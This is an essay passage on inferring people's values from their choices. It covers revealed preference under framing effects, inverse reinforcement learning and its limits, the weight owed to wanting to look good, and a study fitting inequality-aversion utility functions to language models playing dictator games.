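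Binmore and Shaked argued that unselfish behaviour fades when the stakes are high. Eckel and Gintis cite an experiment in France and Romania that raised the stakes of an ultimatum game from about $7 to about $350. French responders demanded about 35 per cent of the smaller sum and 29 per cent of the larger one, so their demands rose from about $2.50 to about $100. If rejecting an unfair offer had been worth a fixed $2.50 to them, they would have accepted less than 1 per cent of the larger sum. The norm term must therefore grow almost in proportion to the stakes, as the comparison between the bully experiment and List's also suggests. An analyst who found that returning a favour was worth $5 to a trustee with $30 should not assume that it would still be worth $5 if he had $3,000.

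## Inferring what people value from what they do

A utility function can predict a person's choices without showing what someone else should do on her behalf. Suppose the woman from the opening case asks an assistant, human or machine, to deal with the dollar for her. The assistant has seen her return it when others are present and keep it when alone. If she doesn't care about having an audience, these choices conflict, and at most one of them is a good guide to what she wants. If she does care, each choice is good evidence of what she wants in that setting. Economists have mostly studied an easier version of the problem, in which choices depend on something people are unlikely to care about, such as which box on a form is already ticked.

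### Counting only the choices that agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a cautious rule that counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is framed.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler that can illustrate the rule. Students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money gave the mug a median value of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and could then sell it gave it a median value of $7.12. Suppose one person had both valuations. Under the rule, the mug is better for her than $3 and worse than $8. At $5, she takes the money when choosing but keeps the mug when selling, so the rule doesn't rank the mug against $5.

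The rule never ranks a person's options in a cycle, however inconsistent she is. If tea were better than coffee, coffee better than juice, and juice better than tea, she could never choose from a menu of all three, because a better drink would always be available, yet she has to choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule that respects every choice can rank more options than theirs.

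The rule supports the fewest conclusions about preferences where framing affects choices most. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst discard some choices, such as those people made when a situation confused or manipulated them. The dominated choices in Tversky and Kahneman's concurrent gambles are good candidates, since people abandoned them on reflection. It is harder to find a similar reason to discard either valuation of the mug.

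Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether something is a frame by asking whether it would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks the car, so colour belongs to the option. The credit for returning a dollar goes to whoever decides to return it. If an assistant decides for the woman, the stranger learns more about the assistant than about her. By this test, the audience is at least partly a frame, and the rule can't determine whether returning the dollar is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

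### Learning from people who resist the default

The rule requires each person's choices in several frames, but researchers often see each person choose only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what researchers can still learn from a group. In its example, an internet company asks customers whether it may use their data, and 40 per cent allow it if they have to opt in, compared with 65 per cent if they have to opt out.

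The method needs four assumptions:

- Customers' preferences about their data don't depend on the default.
- The customers who face each default are alike, as they would be if the company assigned defaults at random.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- Nobody chooses an option only when it is *not* the default.

The 40 per cent who opt in would then also share their data if sharing were the default, and the 35 per cent who opt out would refuse under either default. So 75 per cent of customers choose consistently, and 40/75, or 53 per cent, of these prefer to share their data. The other 25 per cent go along with the default, so we can't infer their preferences from their choices. The proportion of all customers who prefer to share therefore lies between 40 and 65 per cent.

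Goldin and Reck apply this to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in 1998. Enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent. By the same arithmetic, 63 per cent of employees were consistent, and 78 per cent of those preferred to enrol. The share of all employees who preferred to enrol depends on what we assume about the ones who followed the default.

| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
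|---|---|
| None | 49 to 86% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 78% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75% |
| They followed it because they had little at stake | 69% |

The second row is doubtful, because groups in which more employees were consistent also had more who preferred to enrol. Making the decision easier is one way to learn about the people who follow defaults. Suppose a simpler form raised the share of consistent customers at the internet company from 75 to 95 per cent, and the share who consistently allow the use of their data from 40 to 45 per cent. Of every 100 customers, 20 would be newly consistent, and only 5 of those would prefer to share their data. That is 25 per cent, compared with 53 per cent of those who were already consistent.

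The method fails if people make the same mistake under both defaults. An employee who neglects her retirement may refuse to enrol either way and regret it later. The method also depends heavily on the first assumption, which we can't test with these data. In the earlier signalling example, 40 per cent of trustees returned the money in private and 90 per cent in public. If we treated the audience as a frame, we would call half of the trustees consistent and conclude that 80 per cent of those prefer returning the money. But the other half return it only in public because they want observers to think well of them, and the calculation ignores that motive.

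### Whether there is a hidden preference to find

Infante and colleagues object to a more ambitious approach called *preference purification*, which tries to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. In their view, this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use the approach assume that the inner agent has consistent preferences, but don't explain how it forms them.

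Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control. Joe is more likely to choose cream cake when the cafeteria displays it prominently. It's hard to see why SuperReasoner wouldn't be too, since seeing the cake may make him want it more without any error in reasoning.

They accept that some choices are mistakes, such as a household paying more than it has to for identical electricity, because everyone agrees that the lower price is better. But people don't all agree on whether a mug is better than $5.

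A defender of purification could reply that purification doesn't require an inner agent. If someone looks after her health, knows that sugar is bad for her and regrets every sugar binge, we have good evidence that she would rather eat fruit. We can infer this from how her attitudes fit together, however her mind produced them. The reply is good for the sugar binges but weaker for the mug, because someone who values the mug at $3.12 in one frame and $7.12 in the other could become consistent by settling on either figure, or on $5, and consistency alone doesn't favour any of them.

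The objection therefore does little to weaken Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which gives no answer in such cases, although Infante and colleagues find the rule unhelpful for that reason. It is a bigger problem for the last three rows of the pension table, which attribute preferences to people who may have had none until the form required one. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that anyone who takes this view should estimate preferences only for the consistent group.

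### Machines that infer goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the machine-learning counterpart of revealed preference. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns to act so that its total score is high. In the inverse problem, the machine observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to work by Ng and Russell in 2000, who looked for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin. Many later versions use something close to the logit rule from the previous section. A machine that had learned the right rewards could work out what to do in a new situation, which it couldn't do if it had only copied behaviour.

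Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't identify the rewards. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The woman's behaviour, for example, has at least three explanations:

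- She wants to return the dollar in company and keep it when alone, and she does what she wants.
- She wants the reverse, and always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing, and follows a fixed routine.

These explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching her for longer can't show which one is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the wants and the planner makes a description barely longer, and the fixed routine is simpler than any realistic account of a person with goals and biases. The argument about simplicity is partly informal, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language we write it in.

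Almost everyone would reject the second and third explanations, but only because they already assume something about how people's actions relate to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They think people share many of them, since we often agree about who is behaving irrationally, so the result is no reason to give up on inferring values. But a machine needs such assumptions as well as data.

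More ordinary disputes have the same structure. Binmore explains behavior by habit, which belongs to the planner, while López-Pérez explains it by the pain of breaking a norm, which belongs to the reward function. Giving trustees practice can separate the two explanations only if practice weakens habits but not preferences.

### When the observer has the wrong model

Most algorithms assume a particular planner. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong assumption about the planner almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The error may also be hard to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the assumed planner is wrong, the method still produces a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

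Some errors are harmless. If people respond half as strongly to differences in reward as the observer assumes, he will estimate every reward at half its true size, which leaves their order unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that when a demonstrator is mistaken about the goal, a reward function learned from her can, with enough data, do about as well in new settings as she would, which is reassuring if her mistake is small.

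Systematic errors are more serious. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies drivers who have to avoid cones and parked cars on a road with icy patches. Its comparison model assumes that drivers notice everything, but can add a bonus or penalty for driving over ice. Under that model, a driver who missed the ice because she was watching the cones could appear to like ice, and a car that learned from her might steer towards it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) addresses a similar problem by modelling imperfect memory, so an observer can attribute a poor choice to forgetting rather than to a strange goal.

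The observer can also be wrong about which motives people have, for example by leaving out altruism, as Stanley and colleagues warn. Suppose a woman values each dollar a stranger gets at 30 cents, whichever of them has more. Given a choice between $10 for herself and nothing for him, or $9 for herself and $4 for him, she takes the second, which is worth 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 10.2 to her. An observer who uses Fehr and Schmidt's function concludes that she dislikes being ahead, with a *β* above 0.2. If he also assumes, as they do, that people mind being behind at least as much, he will predict that, if she gets $5 either way, she would rather the stranger get $10 than $15. In fact she would rather he get $15, so an assistant who relied on the observer's estimate would turn down $5 for the stranger that she wants him to have.

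People can be wrong about each other's motives too. Stanley and colleagues had participants take turns choosing between two splits of money and predicting what someone else would choose. The payoffs varied at random, which made it easier to tell the motives apart. Participants' own choices suggested that they minded being ahead more than being behind, but they initially expected others to mind being behind more. A model in which people gradually revise their beliefs about each motive's strength fitted the predictions better than models in which people sort others into fixed types.

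The experiment deliberately leaves out norms, reputation and self-image, so someone who picks the generous split only because she thinks she ought to will look altruistic. To avoid this error, a machine would have to learn norms as well as preferences. If it concluded that Binmore's Japanese drivers enjoy driving on the left, it would endanger them in France by driving on the left there. To learn less obvious norms, it could ask people to rate how appropriate each action is in each setting, as Krupka and Weber do.

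### Whether wanting to look good is a value

An observer who has estimated the image term correctly still has to decide whether to count it among the person's values. One reason to count it is that people give things up for it, like the dictators in Dana and colleagues' experiment who paid a dollar for secrecy. An assistant who saved them the dollar but let the recipient find out would have served them badly. Wanting other people's respect is also an ordinary desire, and it would be odd to exclude it while counting a taste for cream cake.

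The best argument for setting aside the influence of norms when inferring what people value comes from people who act only to escape pressure, as some households seem to have done in DellaVigna, List and Malmendier's door-to-door experiment. A woman who gives a fundraiser $3 because refusing in person would feel worse has shown that she dislikes refusing, but not that she wants the charity to have her money. She would have been better off if nobody had knocked, yet an observer who took her gift as a sign of generosity might send her more fundraisers.

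These arguments are compatible because they apply to different questions. The image term matters when deciding whether to put her in front of the fundraiser at all, but much less when working out what she would like to happen to the money. An assistant should give weight to her discomfort at being seen to refuse, without inferring that she wants to give in private.

It also helps to know whether she would seek or avoid an audience. But avoidance is weaker evidence of pressure than it seems, because people also avoid reminders of duties they accept on reflection.

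Image deserves less weight when someone is planning for a whole group. In the signalling example, trustees' norm terms average 10. In private, observers learn nothing and estimate everyone's norm term at 10. In public, they estimate it at 11 for the 90 per cent who return the money and at 1 for the 10 per cent who keep it, which again averages 10. Publicity makes more people return the money, but it only redistributes esteem. A planner who counted the esteem some trustees gain but not what others lose would overestimate the benefits of publicity. Pressure can also sustain a custom that most people privately reject, and an observer who mistook their compliance for approval would help sustain it.

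*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, because a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it and people's values may not be comparable enough to produce a complete ranking. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected could agree on. An assistant that handles other people's debts might then return the dollar because a trustworthy agent repays what its client owes, whatever mix of duty and concern for image motivates the client.

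This proposal avoids having to classify every motive, and it gives the stranger's interests some weight. But people have to agree on the standards, and powerful groups may have too much influence over them. The assistant would still need to know a good deal about its client's preferences, since it can't work out from a standard of good service whether she likes tea or coffee. The proposal seems most useful where a client's choices conflict or affect other people, and less useful for everyday tastes.

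### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can apply the same methods to the behaviour of AI systems. In the Federal Reserve paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had openly available language models play a version of the dictator game. They ask whether a utility function can summarise the models' answers, and whether it stays the same when the wording changes, though they don't think the models literally want anything.

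Most of the models often offered about half of the money, though Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing. Cook and colleagues fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's function by maximum likelihood. In the notation used earlier, a model that offers a share *p* of the money gets

*U* = 1 − *p* − *β* max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *α* max(2*p* − 1, 0).

For the models that favoured equal splits, estimates of *β* ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7. Human studies give values of around 0.4 to 0.5 for the two inequality parameters, so Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

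The size of these estimates is doubtful, however. In this formula, utility changes at one constant rate as the offer rises to half, and at another beyond that. An experimenter can estimate from the offers how steep these two slopes are relative to the noise, but can't determine *β*, *α* and the sensitivity *k* separately from two slopes. With *β* = 1.5, *α* = 2 and *k* = 3, the formula predicts the same offers as with *β* = 0.8, *α* = 0.25 and *k* = 10. The data do show that *β* is above 0.5 for a model that usually offers half. To estimate *β* more precisely, an experimenter would have to vary the price of giving, as Andreoni and Miller did with students.

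The effect of wording doesn't depend on these estimates. Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a trader chooses how large a discount to offer an institutional buyer. If the buyer refuses, the trader still gets the full market price, just as the dictator keeps everything if the other player refuses. Offers generally moved towards zero, and both of Meta's Llama 4 models offered nothing. Offers also depended on the role a model was assigned. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 per cent when asked to advise the dictator, but offered about 44 per cent when told to take the dictator's place in the same third-person description.

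These models may still have a stable utility function. People don't usually think that a trader owes an institutional buyer half of his position, so the new wording may change which norm applies. A function with a fixed *φ* and a different *N* for each version could produce the shift. The models may also have been recalling research instead of weighing payoffs. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified one offer on the grounds that people commonly accept 40 to 50 per cent. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, but it is irrelevant when the dictator loses nothing if the offer is refused. According to Cook and colleagues, the currency version seems to work partly by steering models away from what they have learned about such games.

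To test the norm explanation, researchers could have each model rate how appropriate every offer is in both versions, estimate *φ* from its offers in one version, and use that estimate to predict its offers in the other. A successful prediction wouldn't show whether the model was following a norm or giving answers it had learned people approve of. Fine-tuning rewards answers that people like, so it could produce something resembling an image term even when nobody in the game is watching.
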